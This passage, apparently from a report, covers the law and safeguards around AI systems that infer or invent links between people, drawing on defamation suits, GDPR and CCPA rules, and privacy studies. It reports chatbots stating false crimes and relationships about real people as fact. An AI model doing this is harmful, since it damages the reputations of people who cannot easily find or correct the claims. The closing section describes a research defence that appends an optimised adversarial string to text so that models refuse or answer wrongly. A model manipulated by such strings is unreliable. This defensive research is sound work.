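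Several commentators, including the speakers in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), expect the defence to fail for text that a model writes. Baughman expects the same in *Defamation by chatbot*, but is one of Starbuck's lawyers and has an interest in the outcome. In *Bouck*, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's AI tools could make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this was an early ruling that doesn't bind other courts. Google's motion in *Starbuck* didn't settle the point either, since it concerned only publication, actual malice and damage.

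Section 230 also covers users, so someone who pastes a chatbot's answer unchanged into an online post might argue that the AI company provided the information. The argument is weaker if they add their own accusation. The law doesn't cover what a manager says aloud in a meeting.

### The invented links in the cases so far

Most of the lawsuits are about invented crimes, but several involve a false tie as well.

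| Dispute | False tie | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Posts as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer | The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Battle v. Microsoft | The identity of a convicted namesake | The court sent the case to arbitration in October 2024 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Alleged: participation in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol | The parties settled in August 2025 |
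| Starbuck v. Google | Alleged: an ex-wife who doesn't exist | The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Alleged: a life sentence, apparently another man's | The judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene amended it in October |
| Senator Blackburn's complaint to Google | A sexual relationship with a state trooper | Blackburn had not sued by December 2025 |

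The invented ex-wife appears as an accuser in two of the 22 statements against Starbuck. A made-up relationship can make a made-up accusation more believable, because readers expect a former spouse to know what someone is like at home.

The AI Overview may have given Keene the history of someone he really was connected to. A television series tells how the FBI sent Keene to befriend a suspected serial killer in prison, and the life sentence in the AI Overview seems to belong to that man.

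Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, complained to Google in 2025 that its Gemma model had generated a false claim that she had a relationship with a trooper that included non-consensual acts. Such a statement could clearly harm a reputation, but as a senator, she would have to prove actual malice.

Browning (2026) also covers Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had described him as a guilty participant in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Hood was connected to the scandal, but the model reversed his role in it.

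### England and Germany

English law is easier on the claimant, because the defendant has to prove that the statement is true and the claimant doesn't normally have to prove fault. In *Newstead v. London Express* (1940), a newspaper accurately reported that a Harold Newstead from Camberwell, aged 30, had committed bigamy. Another Harold Newstead of about the same age, also from Camberwell, sued and won, but the jury awarded him only one farthing (a quarter of a penny).

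That claim might not succeed today, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A false statement that Dana was having an affair could meet this test if it got Dana dismissed, even if only one manager read it, but a false statement that Dana was someone's cousin would not.

English courts also distinguish between a claim that someone did something, a claim that there are reasonable grounds to suspect it, and a claim that there are grounds to investigate. "Dana may be having an affair" could therefore carry a less serious meaning than "Dana is having an affair", but the provider might still have to prove that there were reasonable grounds for suspicion. *Walters* is a poor guide to how an English court would rule because, as Tedone notes, it rested on Georgia's defamation law and US free-speech principles.

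German courts can order a company to stop repeating a false statement without finding that it was at fault. In 2026 a Munich court did so against Google at the request of two publishing companies. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* recounts that Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word "scam" to searches for one of the companies, and that this search produced an AI Overview that began by confirming the company's "dubious business practices". The system had confused the publishers with other firms suspected of fraud. ASIS (2026) describes the error as inventing connections, and reports that Google left it uncorrected after the publishers formally demanded that it stop.

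Google relied on the protection that search engines have when they list other people's pages. According to UTS (2026), it argued that it hadn't adopted the third-party content as its own. But the court treated the overview as Google's own statement. Google has said it will appeal.

A Hamburg court had made a similar order against xAI in September 2025, after Grok falsely claimed that taxpayers' money funded the campaign group Campact. Because that order was urgent and concerned an organisation's finances, it is weaker guidance on links between people than the Munich case. But an order that stops the claim may help someone like Dana more than damages years later.

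### Why private individuals seldom sue

Most people in Dana's position would never learn that they had a claim. The manager can read the answer and draw a conclusion without Dana knowing. Unlike a newspaper article, a chatbot's answer may differ from one reader to the next, so Dana can't expect to find the false link by asking the same question. The provider may have logs, but Dana would usually have to start a lawsuit to get them.

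Cost is another obstacle. Some US states have laws that let defendants challenge weak lawsuits over public speech early in the case. The Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* explains that the stricter laws make a claimant who loses the challenge pay the defendant's legal fees. These laws mostly cover speech on matters of public interest, so they may not apply to speech about a private romance, but a defendant can still spend months arguing that they do. A claimant who has accepted a provider's terms of use may also have to arbitrate privately.

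Starbuck could publicise his complaints to a large following and is seeking $15 million, whereas Dana might be able to prove only that one manager read one false sentence. To win, Dana would have to repeat the claim in public documents, answer questions from Google's or OpenAI's lawyers about every real relationship that might explain it, and spend far more than a court was likely to award. For most private individuals, asking the provider to correct the answer is the only realistic first step.

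## Finding which privacy rules apply to an inferred link

Defamation law can't help Dana and Milo if they really are a couple. Privacy law might, because much of it applies to true links as well as false ones. In the European Union, one general law covers almost every organisation that handles information about people. The United States has no national equivalent, so Dana's position there would depend on the state, the type of company and what somebody did with the link.

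### Personal data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It isn't obvious that this includes a conclusion somebody has drawn, and two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support different answers.

In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see officials' legal analysis of their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the analysis was not. In *Nowak* (2017), an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. The comments were also information about the examiner, and the Court accepted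 that one piece of information can be the personal data of several people.

"Dana and Milo are a couple" is a statement about both of them, so under *Nowak* it is the personal data of each, even if it's false. *YS* may still matter for the reasoning behind it, so a company might have to show Dana the conclusion but not an internal note on why people who lend out a garden together usually live together.

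Dana's posts carry no real name, so whether they are personal data can depend on who holds them. The current rule comes from *EDPS v SRB*. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the case. An EU body that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors, and passed some to Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The Court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people.

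The forum where Dana posts probably has an email address for the account, so it holds personal data, though an ordinary reader of the same posts may not. But the test for personal data considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, and agents like the one Lermen and colleagues tested have made those means cheap. A company that runs such an agent on Dana's posts can hardly argue that it had no way to find out who Dana was.

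The same judgment matters to a company that replaces names before sending staff emails to an AI vendor. The Court held that the duty to tell people where their data will go depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them. The company therefore has to inform its staff even if the vendor can't tell who they are.

It is harder to say whether a model's weights contain personal data, because they have no entry for Dana. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of getting personal data by asking it questions, is insignificant. A few months earlier, Hamburg's data-protection authority had argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, only fragments of words and the statistical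 relations between them.

Staufer's results are hard to reconcile with Hamburg's position, because some models consistently assigned higher probability to true facts than to false ones about people who weren't famous. The disagreement matters less once the model answers a question, because an answer that names Dana and Milo is personal data on either view.

An organisation also needs a lawful basis for inferring the link. It would usually have to rely on "legitimate interests", which means it must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and not override the interests of the people concerned. An insurer investigating one suspicious collision could probably meet this test. A company looking for couples among all 10,000 of its employees probably couldn't, especially if it was wrong about nearly all the couples it identified.

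### California's definition and the exclusion for public information

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), lists inferences among the types of personal information it covers. A state legislator asked the Attorney General whether people could demand to see inferences a company had generated itself. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, Bonta and Lee (2022) answered that people could, and gave "married" as an example of an inference.

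The law covers an inference only if the company drew it from the types of information the law lists and uses it to build a profile of the person. For example, a company builds a profile when it records "partner: Milo" to decide what to sell Dana, but not when it works out a full postcode to deliver a parcel and then deletes the postcode.

Companies had suggested that showing people these inferences would expose trade secrets. Bonta and Lee replied that a company has to disclose only what its algorithm concluded about the person, not the algorithm itself. If the company still claims an inference is a trade secret, it has to explain why and bears the burden of proof.

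The CCPA doesn't treat publicly available information as personal information. According to Bonta and Lee, a company must still disclose an inference it drew from public sources, even if it doesn't have to disclose the sources. Dana could therefore learn that a company had recorded Milo as a partner, but might not see the newsletter it used. Bonta and Lee's opinion is guidance that courts may follow or reject.

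The exclusion has grown a lot since 2018, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435* (2026) recounts. It originally covered only government records, and only when a company used them for a purpose compatible with the reason the government kept them. That condition came close to contextual integrity. The legislature removed it in 2019. A ballot measure in 2020 then added two more categories:

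- Information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public.
- Information that the person disclosed to somebody who then made it available, if the person hadn't restricted it to a specific audience.

The second category fits the charity's newsletter closely. Dana and Milo told the charity about their garden, probably without saying who else could know, and the charity printed it. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo for California's privacy regulator, called this category a loophole because people rarely get a real chance to set such limits. Senate Bill 435 would have deleted the category and made the other one depend on whether the information was actually public rather than on what a business believed. A committee held the bill back on August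 13, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, so the exclusion is unchanged.

California has gone further than the EU in addressing models themselves. AB 1008 (California Legislature, 2024) specifies that personal information can exist in various formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. An assessor there therefore doesn't have to settle whether a model's weights "store" a link.

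### When a link gets extra protection

The GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. A partner's name isn't special category data in itself, but it can reveal a person's sexual orientation, which is. In C-184/20, a Lithuanian case decided in 2022, the Court of Justice considered whether that makes the name special category data too.

Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The head of one such body, who hadn't filed a declaration, challenged the commission's decision against him.

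The GDPR's wording caused the difficulty. It restricts data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, beliefs or union membership, but for health, sex life and sexual orientation it restricts data "concerning" them. "Concerning" could imply a more direct connection, in which case the rule would not cover a name that only lets a reader deduce someone's orientation.

The Court rejected that reading for two reasons. The GDPR's definition of health data includes the word "reveal", so the two terms don't mark a consistent difference. A narrow reading would also defeat the purpose of giving sensitive data stronger protection. Publishing data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation therefore counts as processing special category data.

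The Court also ruled that publishing the partners' names went too far. Many of the people named held no public post, anyone in the world could read the declarations, and combining the information could give a detailed picture of a person's private life. A declaration could achieve its purpose by mentioning "a partner" and that partner's relevant business interests. The commission had argued that it lacked the staff to check every declaration itself, but the Court held that a lack of resources couldn't justify the interference.

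The judgment concerned publication by a public authority, and its formal answer covers only sexual orientation, although the Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions and union membership. In *What is in a name?*, the law firm Bird & Bird argues that the Court could have read "concerning" more narrowly, because a name like Alex or Pat is only a combination of letters. The objection has some force, because the Court's reasoning, taken literally, could turn an employer's list of pension beneficiaries into special category data.

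Later judgments have nevertheless widened the rule. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that the prohibition applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for a pharmacy medicine is health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine. A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by arguing that a link is false or only likely.

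On this reasoning, a romantic link between two named people will nearly always be special category data, even if they are a man and a woman. The same is true of membership of a union, political party or congregation. Most kinship and professional links won't be special category data, but a link between a therapist and a client would be, because it would reveal something about the client's health.

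Explicit consent is one exception, though Dana can't consent for Milo. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". This exception fits Dana and Milo poorly because the charity published the newsletter. The Court has also interpreted it narrowly. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), it held that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event didn't allow Facebook to use other data about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, for advertising.

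California gives extra protection to information about sexual orientation, religious beliefs and union membership, among other subjects. It also protects the contents of emails and text messages, unless the business is their intended recipient. But the law generally lets people limit how a business uses sensitive information rather than prohibiting its use, and the exclusion for public information also applies. In late August 2026 the legislature passed another bill on sensitive information (LegiScan, *CA AB1542*). Anyone assessing a system in California will need to check whether it has become law.

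### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. One amendment would have changed the definition of personal data so that information didn't count as personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person, even if somebody else could. *EDPS v SRB* already allows that result in some circumstances, but the amendment would have made it a general rule. A company could then have stored Dana's pseudonymous posts without the GDPR applying, for as long as it didn't try to find out who had written them.

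The EU's governments resisted this change from the start. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the change's apparent removal from an early compromise text. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that by May 21 the governments' compromise had deleted three of the Commission's four principal GDPR reforms. The governments agreed on their joint position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

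That position keeps the existing definition of personal data, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would also let developers train AI models on sensitive data, subject to new safeguards. That could make it easier to train a model on text that reveals romantic links, but it wouldn't necessarily permit disclosing those links in the model's output.

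A leaked draft of the Commission's proposal would have limited special protection to data that directly reveals something sensitive. Of the changes considered, this one would have mattered most to inferred links, and it would have undone much of the ruling in C-184/20. The Commission dropped it before publishing the formal proposal.

The governments, the Commission and the European Parliament can't begin final negotiations until the Parliament has agreed its own position, and it hadn't done so when White reported in late October. The existing GDPR therefore still applies to these cases in December 2026.

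### Who has to follow the rules

The GDPR doesn't apply to someone acting purely for personal or household purposes. If Milo's neighbour asks a chatbot whether Milo and Dana are a couple, and keeps the answer private, the neighbour probably breaks no data-protection rule.

This exemption is narrow. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had posted web pages about her parish colleagues. The Court held that publishing information to an unlimited audience on the internet wasn't a household activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), it reached the same conclusion about a home security camera that also filmed the street. The neighbour would lose the exemption by posting the chatbot's answer publicly.

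The neighbour's exemption doesn't protect the chatbot's provider, because the GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for household activities. The GDPR's main duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. A provider is normally the controller when it trains a model or runs a public chatbot. When a business connects a model to its employees' mailboxes, the business is normally the controller, and the provider may only be following the business's instructions.

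A task force of EU data-protection authorities concluded in 2024 that OpenAI couldn't make ChatGPT's users responsible for the company's own compliance through a clause in its terms. Similarly, if Dana's employer had given every manager unrestricted access to an agent that reads staff emails, it couldn't simply blame a curious manager.

California's law covers fewer organisations. It applies to for-profit businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million, handle the information of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It doesn't cover the neighbour, the charity or a government agency.

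### What Dana and Milo can demand

Under the GDPR, an organisation that gets information about someone from another source must normally tell that person within a month. In a 2024 case from Hungary, the EU's Court of Justice applied the same rules to data that an organisation generates itself, so the duty extends to inferred links. An organisation may skip the notice if giving it would take disproportionate effort. A chatbot provider with data on millions of strangers could plausibly argue this, but an employer that has its staff's email addresses could not.

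Dana can also demand a copy of the data and any available information about its source. This right works well for a stored record such as "Dana is Milo's partner", but badly for training data. In June 2023, one person asked OpenAI for everything about them that it had used in training. According to the *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, OpenAI replied that it had no index of the people in its training data. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that this wouldn't find every mention of the person.

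OpenAI searched its training data for the person's email address, didn't find it, and promised to filter their verified details out of future training. The regulator closed the case in May 2025, after the person stopped replying, without ruling on whether such a search is enough. It clearly isn't enough for links, because it would miss the newsletter's line about Dana and Milo, which contains neither of their email addresses.

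Either person can ask an organisation to correct a false link. If the record reads "Dana and Milo are a couple" but they are siblings, the error is clear. "80% likely to be a couple" is harder to challenge, because the organisation can reply that it accurately recorded the system's estimate. *Nowak* suggests judging accuracy by the purpose of the data. If the organisation treats every estimate above 75% as a couple, Dana has a good argument that the record is inaccurate for that purpose. The GDPR also lets people add a statement to an incomplete record, such as "Milo is my brother".

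Dana can object to processing that rests on legitimate interests. The organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh Dana's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. If the objection succeeds, or the processing was unlawful from the start, Dana can demand erasure, though deleting a record is much easier than removing something from a trained model. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, which would protect a journalist who had found an official's undeclared spouse.

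Californians can ask a business to show them the information it holds about them and correct errors, and can stop it from selling their information. They can also have information deleted, but only if the business collected it *from* them. Bonta and Lee stressed that the right to see information is broader and covers everything collected *about* the person. Dana could therefore make a company show its inference about Milo, but might not be able to make the company delete an inference based on somebody else's newsletter.

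The state's separate Delete Act closes part of this gap. It lets a person send a single request that requires every registered data broker to delete the information it holds on them, whatever its source. Public information is again exempt. By Bonta and Lee's reasoning, a broker might have to delete its inference "possible associate: Milo" but could keep the property record it was based on.

### When the two people disagree

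Suppose the link is true and Dana wants the employer to record it so that Milo can join the company's health plan, but Milo wants no record. Both have rights over the sentence that states the link. The GDPR has no rule about whose wishes prevail, so the employer has to weigh their interests.

Requests for a copy are similar. An organisation mustn't harm other people's rights by answering Dana's request, but it can't withhold everything just because some of it concerns Milo. If they are a couple, hiding Milo's name from Dana would protect nobody, but if the link is false, a full copy could give Dana a stranger's race times and address.

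The Court's solution in C-184/20 can settle some of these disputes. An organisation can often record or disclose that Dana has a partner with a relevant interest without naming the partner. That would be enough to keep Dana away from a contract with the partner's company. Withholding the name would also work for a donor-conceived child who needs a medical history, but not for one who wants to know who the donor was.

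In California, the rights to see, correct and delete information don't cover household data or information that belongs to another person. A record that Dana and Milo share a home may fall within these exceptions, and if it does, neither could use those rights to challenge it.

### The Holmen complaint

The best-known test of the GDPR's duty of accuracy for chatbots is a complaint that the privacy group noyb (2025) filed with Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who isn't a public figure. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence.

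ChatGPT invented the crime, but several details around it were true. Holmen does have three sons, the home town was right, and the age gap between the two supposed victims was close to a real one. Some of this could be luck, since a model that guesses a large Norwegian city and a family of boys will occasionally be right. The true details still make the answer more dangerous, because someone who knows the family would recognise them and might believe the rest. An answer that correctly named Dana's brother before inventing an affair would have the same effect.

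The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase errors without delay. noyb argues that OpenAI broke this rule. noyb asked the authority to make the company delete the false answer and adjust the model, restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and consider a fine. According to the complaint, OpenAI had replied to Holmen with a template answer. noyb concedes in the complaint that ChatGPT may be less likely to repeat the story now that it can search the web.

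OpenAI warns users that answers may be inaccurate. Such a warning helped it win *Walters*, but may protect it less in Europe. The authorities' task force concluded in 2024 that telling users that a chatbot is unreliable isn't enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy.

In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen raises the prior question of whether every invented statement about a real person is personal data. On Jansen's analysis, the answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A comic story in which Dana and Milo get married on the moon might fall outside the GDPR, but a plain statement that they are married would be covered. ChatGPT presented Holmen's supposed crime as fact, so this distinction is unlikely to help OpenAI.

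noyb had argued that Norway should handle the complaint because OpenAI's Dublin office made no real decisions about the model, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 2025. According to noyb, the case was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after it began. Until an authority rules, nobody can say with confidence what a provider must do when a chatbot invents a link.

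### Private facts and intrusion

Outside California, most US states would let Dana sue for invasion of privacy over publicised private facts only if the facts reached a wide audience, the disclosure was highly offensive, and the public had no legitimate interest in it. A chatbot's answer to one manager doesn't meet the first condition, which also applies to false light claims.

These courts have also given little weight to the difference between a secret and something only certain people know. In 1975 Oliver Sipple helped stop an assassination attempt on President Ford, and newspapers then reported that he was gay, which his family hadn't known. A California appeals court rejected his claim in 1984. It found that many people in San Francisco already knew and that the story was newsworthy. If Dana's whole street knows about Milo, a court might reason the same way about Dana's office.

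A claim for intrusion covers a highly offensive intrusion into someone's private affairs, such as breaking into Dana's mailbox to find messages from Milo, even if nothing is made public. Reading a public newsletter isn't an intrusion, and courts have been reluctant to treat drawing conclusions as one. In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), an Illinois court rejected a claim by cardholders whose spending the company had analysed to sort them into marketing groups, holding that they had given the company their purchase records voluntarily. But in 2020 a federal appeals court let users sue Facebook for tracking their browsing while they were logged out, partly because so much data could reveal so much about them.

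Someone in hiding may have a better claim. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), a man bought a woman's workplace address from an online investigation service, then went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that investigators who sell such information must take reasonable care not to expose the person to harm. A service that sells the addresses of a person's relatives could face a similar argument, though the decision binds only New Hampshire courts.

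### Credit reports and a profile that got a marriage wrong

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people more power over false links, but it applies only to companies that assemble information about people for decisions on matters such as loans, insurance, jobs and tenancies. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, show people their files and investigate disputes.

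*Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) concerned a claim under this law against a people-search site. Thomas Robins alleged that his Spokeo profile described him as a married man in his fifties with children, a job, a graduate degree and wealth, and that all of this was wrong. He was looking for work at the time, and argued that the profile made him seem overqualified and, because of his supposed family, less able to move.

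The US Supreme Court held that Robins couldn't sue merely because Spokeo had broken a procedural rule. He had to show a concrete harm, and some errors, such as a wrong postcode, probably cause none. The Court sent the case back, and in 2017 an appeals court let it continue because employers may care about details such as marital status. "Married" is an attribute rather than a link, but the case shows an advantage of credit-reporting law over defamation, because it can cover a mistake that loses someone a job without hurting their reputation.

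The main weakness of the Fair Credit Reporting Act is its scope. People-search sites usually tell customers not to use their profiles for hiring or lending, and argue that the Act therefore doesn't apply to them. In 2012 Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission claims that it had marketed profiles to recruiters anyway. In late 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to bring many more data brokers under the Act, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

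A general chatbot probably falls outside the Act too, because its provider doesn't assemble reports for employers. A company that sells AI background checks on job applicants is much more likely to be covered. If its system reports that an applicant is the partner of a convicted fraudster, the applicant can dispute the link without proving that it is defamatory.

### Whether an inference should have to be reasonable

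Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that even the GDPR protects people too little against inferences, because it gives them more control over the data that goes into a system than over the conclusions it produces. They propose a new right for "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, or which are hard to verify but affect important decisions.

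Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to show that the source data is an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant to an acceptable purpose, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge an inference that failed any of these tests.

A search for couples among a company's employees would probably fail all three. Dana's pseudonymous posts are a doubtful basis for it, the employer rarely needs to know who is dating whom, and results with a precision of 0.18% aren't reliable. A search for undeclared marriages between officials and contractors could pass if it used public registers and someone checked the results. The proposal therefore separates these cases better than a rule against combining public facts would. It is still only a proposal, although parts of it resemble the GDPR's existing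 requirements of fairness and accuracy.

In the United States, such a right would face objections under free-speech law. Jane Bambauer, in *Is Data Speech?* (2014), argues that the First Amendment should protect the creation of knowledge from data, because people need information before they can have anything to say. On this view, a government interferes with thought and speech when it stops someone from concluding that Dana and Milo are a couple, even if a computer made the inference.

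The strongest judicial support comes from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs individual doctors prescribed, to keep drug companies from using them for marketing. The Supreme Court struck down the law and treated the creation and dissemination of information as speech. But it objected mainly that Vermont had singled out marketing by drug companies while letting others use the same records. It suggested that a privacy law with broader coverage and fewer exceptions would be easier to defend.

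The argument also has limits. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from photos on public websites, argued that the First Amendment protected its analysis of them. In 2021, an Illinois court refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the company on that ground, and the company settled the following year. Measuring a face in a public photo is similar to inferring a link from a public newsletter, because both extract something that no one chose to publish. But the lawsuit relied on an Illinois law about biometric data, so a court might not apply the same reasoning to ordinary text.

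Bambauer's argument seems strongest against a rule that forbids people to draw a conclusion from public text or repeat it. It is weaker against a duty to show Dana the inference, or to check it before selling it to an employer. Credit-reporting law has imposed similar duties for more than 50 years. A US version of the right to reasonable inferences would therefore have the best chance of withstanding the argument if it required inferences used in commercial decisions to be reliable, but did not require their source to be an "acceptable" basis.

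### Gaps in the rules

| Question | EU | California | Other US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover an inferred link? | Yes, whether true or false, but perhaps not the reasoning behind it | Yes, if a business uses it to build a profile; the public text behind it may be exempt | Only where a specific law applies, such as credit reporting |
| Does it cover a link inside a model? | Only if someone could realistically extract it | Yes, if the system can output it | No general rule |
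| Does a romantic link get extra protection? | Almost certainly, though C-184/20 itself concerned official publication | Yes, if it reveals sexual orientation, but public information is exempt | In some states; Colorado's rules cover sensitive inferences |
| Does the law bind a curious neighbour? | Not unless the neighbour publishes the link | No | Yes, through privacy lawsuits, but one private question rarely meets their conditions |
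| Can Dana see the link? | Yes, but a provider may be unable to find it in training data | Yes, unless the business proves it is a trade secret | Yes, in a credit-reporting file |
| Can Dana have it corrected or deleted? | Yes in principle; the leading chatbot complaint is undecided | Correction yes; deletion only if the information came from Dana or a data broker holds it | Dana can dispute errors in a credit-reporting file |
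| What if Dana and Milo disagree? | The organisation weighs their interests, with no fixed rule | Neither may have a right over household data | No general rule |
| Must the inference be reasonable? | It must be fair and accurate, but there is no separate right | No general requirement | Credit-reporting companies need reasonable procedures |

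## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

Most legal rights over an inferred link help only after somebody has inferred it. Safeguards can work earlier, on the text or network data a system uses, the model itself, or the product built around it. Each safeguard blocks only some of the ways a system can infer a link, so an assessor should first find out how the system does it. For instance, removing a fact from a model's weights doesn't stop an agent from finding that fact in a newsletter.

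### Limiting bulk collection

A website can require a login to read old posts, limit how many pages a visitor can open in an hour, and ask search engines not to index its archive. These measures mainly hinder searches that need a lot of text. The Instagram classifiers used around 800 posts per person in Los Angeles, and Reddit users were much easier to match if they had discussed ten films rather than one.

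Access limits do little to protect Dana and Milo, because an agent could open the three pages about them and stay well below the limit. These limits also obstruct historians and journalists, so a site may need a separate way to approve research access. To test a limit, the operator can set up invented accounts and measure how many posts from those accounts an outside program collects in a day.

### Rewriting revealing posts

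People can only rewrite a revealing post if they recognise that it is revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well 240 US adults could tell. Each participant read four short synthetic comments and judged which of eight attributes, such as age or relationship status, a model could infer from each. A model could infer only one attribute per comment, and participants spotted it 48% of the time, against 40% for random guessing. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

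Participants then rewrote each comment to hide the attribute, and the researchers checked whether a model could still infer it. Participants' rewrites prevented the inference 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal details, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced them with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer. In one comment, replacing "my wife" with a placeholder hid the marriage, but replacing it with "a family member" didn't, because the model inferred that someone with a family was probably married.

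Paraphrasing was the most common rewriting method and the least successful. Among 124 rewrites that Wang and colleagues examined closely, 37% of the paraphrases worked, compared with 63% of the rewrites that deleted something, 67% of those that made a detail more general and 71% of those that added ambiguity. They chose roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so these figures help rank the methods but overstate how often each would work.

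In the charity's newsletter, "We're grateful for Dana and Milo's lovely garden" paraphrases the original and keeps the clue. "Thanks to everyone who lent us a garden" removes the clue, but it no longer thanks Dana and Milo by name. Links are probably harder to foresee than the attributes in this study, because the clues are usually spread across several texts and the writer may have seen only one.

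### Tracing an inference to particular posts

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for the posts behind an inference. The program stores each post in its own numbered file. A language model reads the files and builds a graph of the people, places, jobs and habits they mention and how these relate. Each entry in the graph keeps the number of the post it came from. The program also summarizes closely connected groups of entries.

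To infer an attribute, the program retrieves the relevant part of the graph and prompts the model for an answer and the entries that support it. The program then looks up the post numbers for those entries in its own index, so the model can't cite a post that doesn't exist, although it can still cite an irrelevant one.

The researchers tried this with GPT-4o on 208 real Reddit users and correctly inferred their age or sex 84.6% of the time. The median answer used 2.6% of a user's posts for age and 3.1% for sex. Two annotators, who didn't know which posts the program had cited, judged that the cited posts supported the answer 85% of the time, compared with 33% for random posts by the same user.

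The researchers then took 30 users whose attributes the program had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the graph and ran the inference again. Accuracy fell from 100% to 73.3%. Deleting the same number of random posts lowered it to 88.3%, so nearly 12 points of the fall may have had little to do with which posts they deleted. Rebuilding the graph could itself have changed some answers. Deleting the cited posts rather than random ones accounted for the other 15 points.

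Nearly three quarters of the inferences could therefore still be made, because other posts held similar clues. Khan and colleagues suggest repeating the process, rewriting the newly cited posts each time. Their experiments covered attributes, including relationship status on a synthetic dataset, but not links between named people. An assessor could adapt the method by loading the posts of two invented or consenting people into one graph and tracing the entry that connects them.

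The graph is itself a risk because it makes scattered clues easier to combine and resembles the stored relationships that outsiders extracted from GraphRAG. Whoever runs such an audit should delete the graph afterwards.

### Automatic defences

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, combined two defences. The first rewrites the text, and it decides what to change by finding the words that a model gives most attention when inferring an attribute and asking a model to explain the inference step by step.

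The second defence adds a short string of characters to the end of the text. A program repeatedly swaps parts of the string at random and keeps the version that makes the model most likely to begin its answer with "I" and continue with "cannot" or "apologize". Together, the two defences cut attribute inference accuracy from around 50% to below 5% on open models. For relationship status, rewriting alone lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 13B from 57% to 29%, and the string alone lowered it to zero.

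Finding the string requires the probabilities a model assigns to each word, so the researchers used only rewriting against closed models. Rewriting cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to about 27% on one dataset, and from 71% to between 34% and 41% on another. It also made the text somewhat less readable and less faithful to the original meaning. A model graded the results at 81% to 87%, compared with 88% to 92% for an older method that hid less information.

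The 5% figure is probably fragile, because anyone who cuts off the odd string before giving the text to a model leaves only the rewriting to protect it. Qwen 2.5 also tended to answer even after starting to refuse, so for that model Yan and colleagues used a string that led it to a wrong answer instead. A wrong answer may be acceptable for an attribute such as age, but a wrong answer about a relationship could name Piotr instead of Milo and harm somebody new. To test either defence, the assessor should give the protected text, with and without the string, to several models that weren't used to design the defence.

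### Protecting photos

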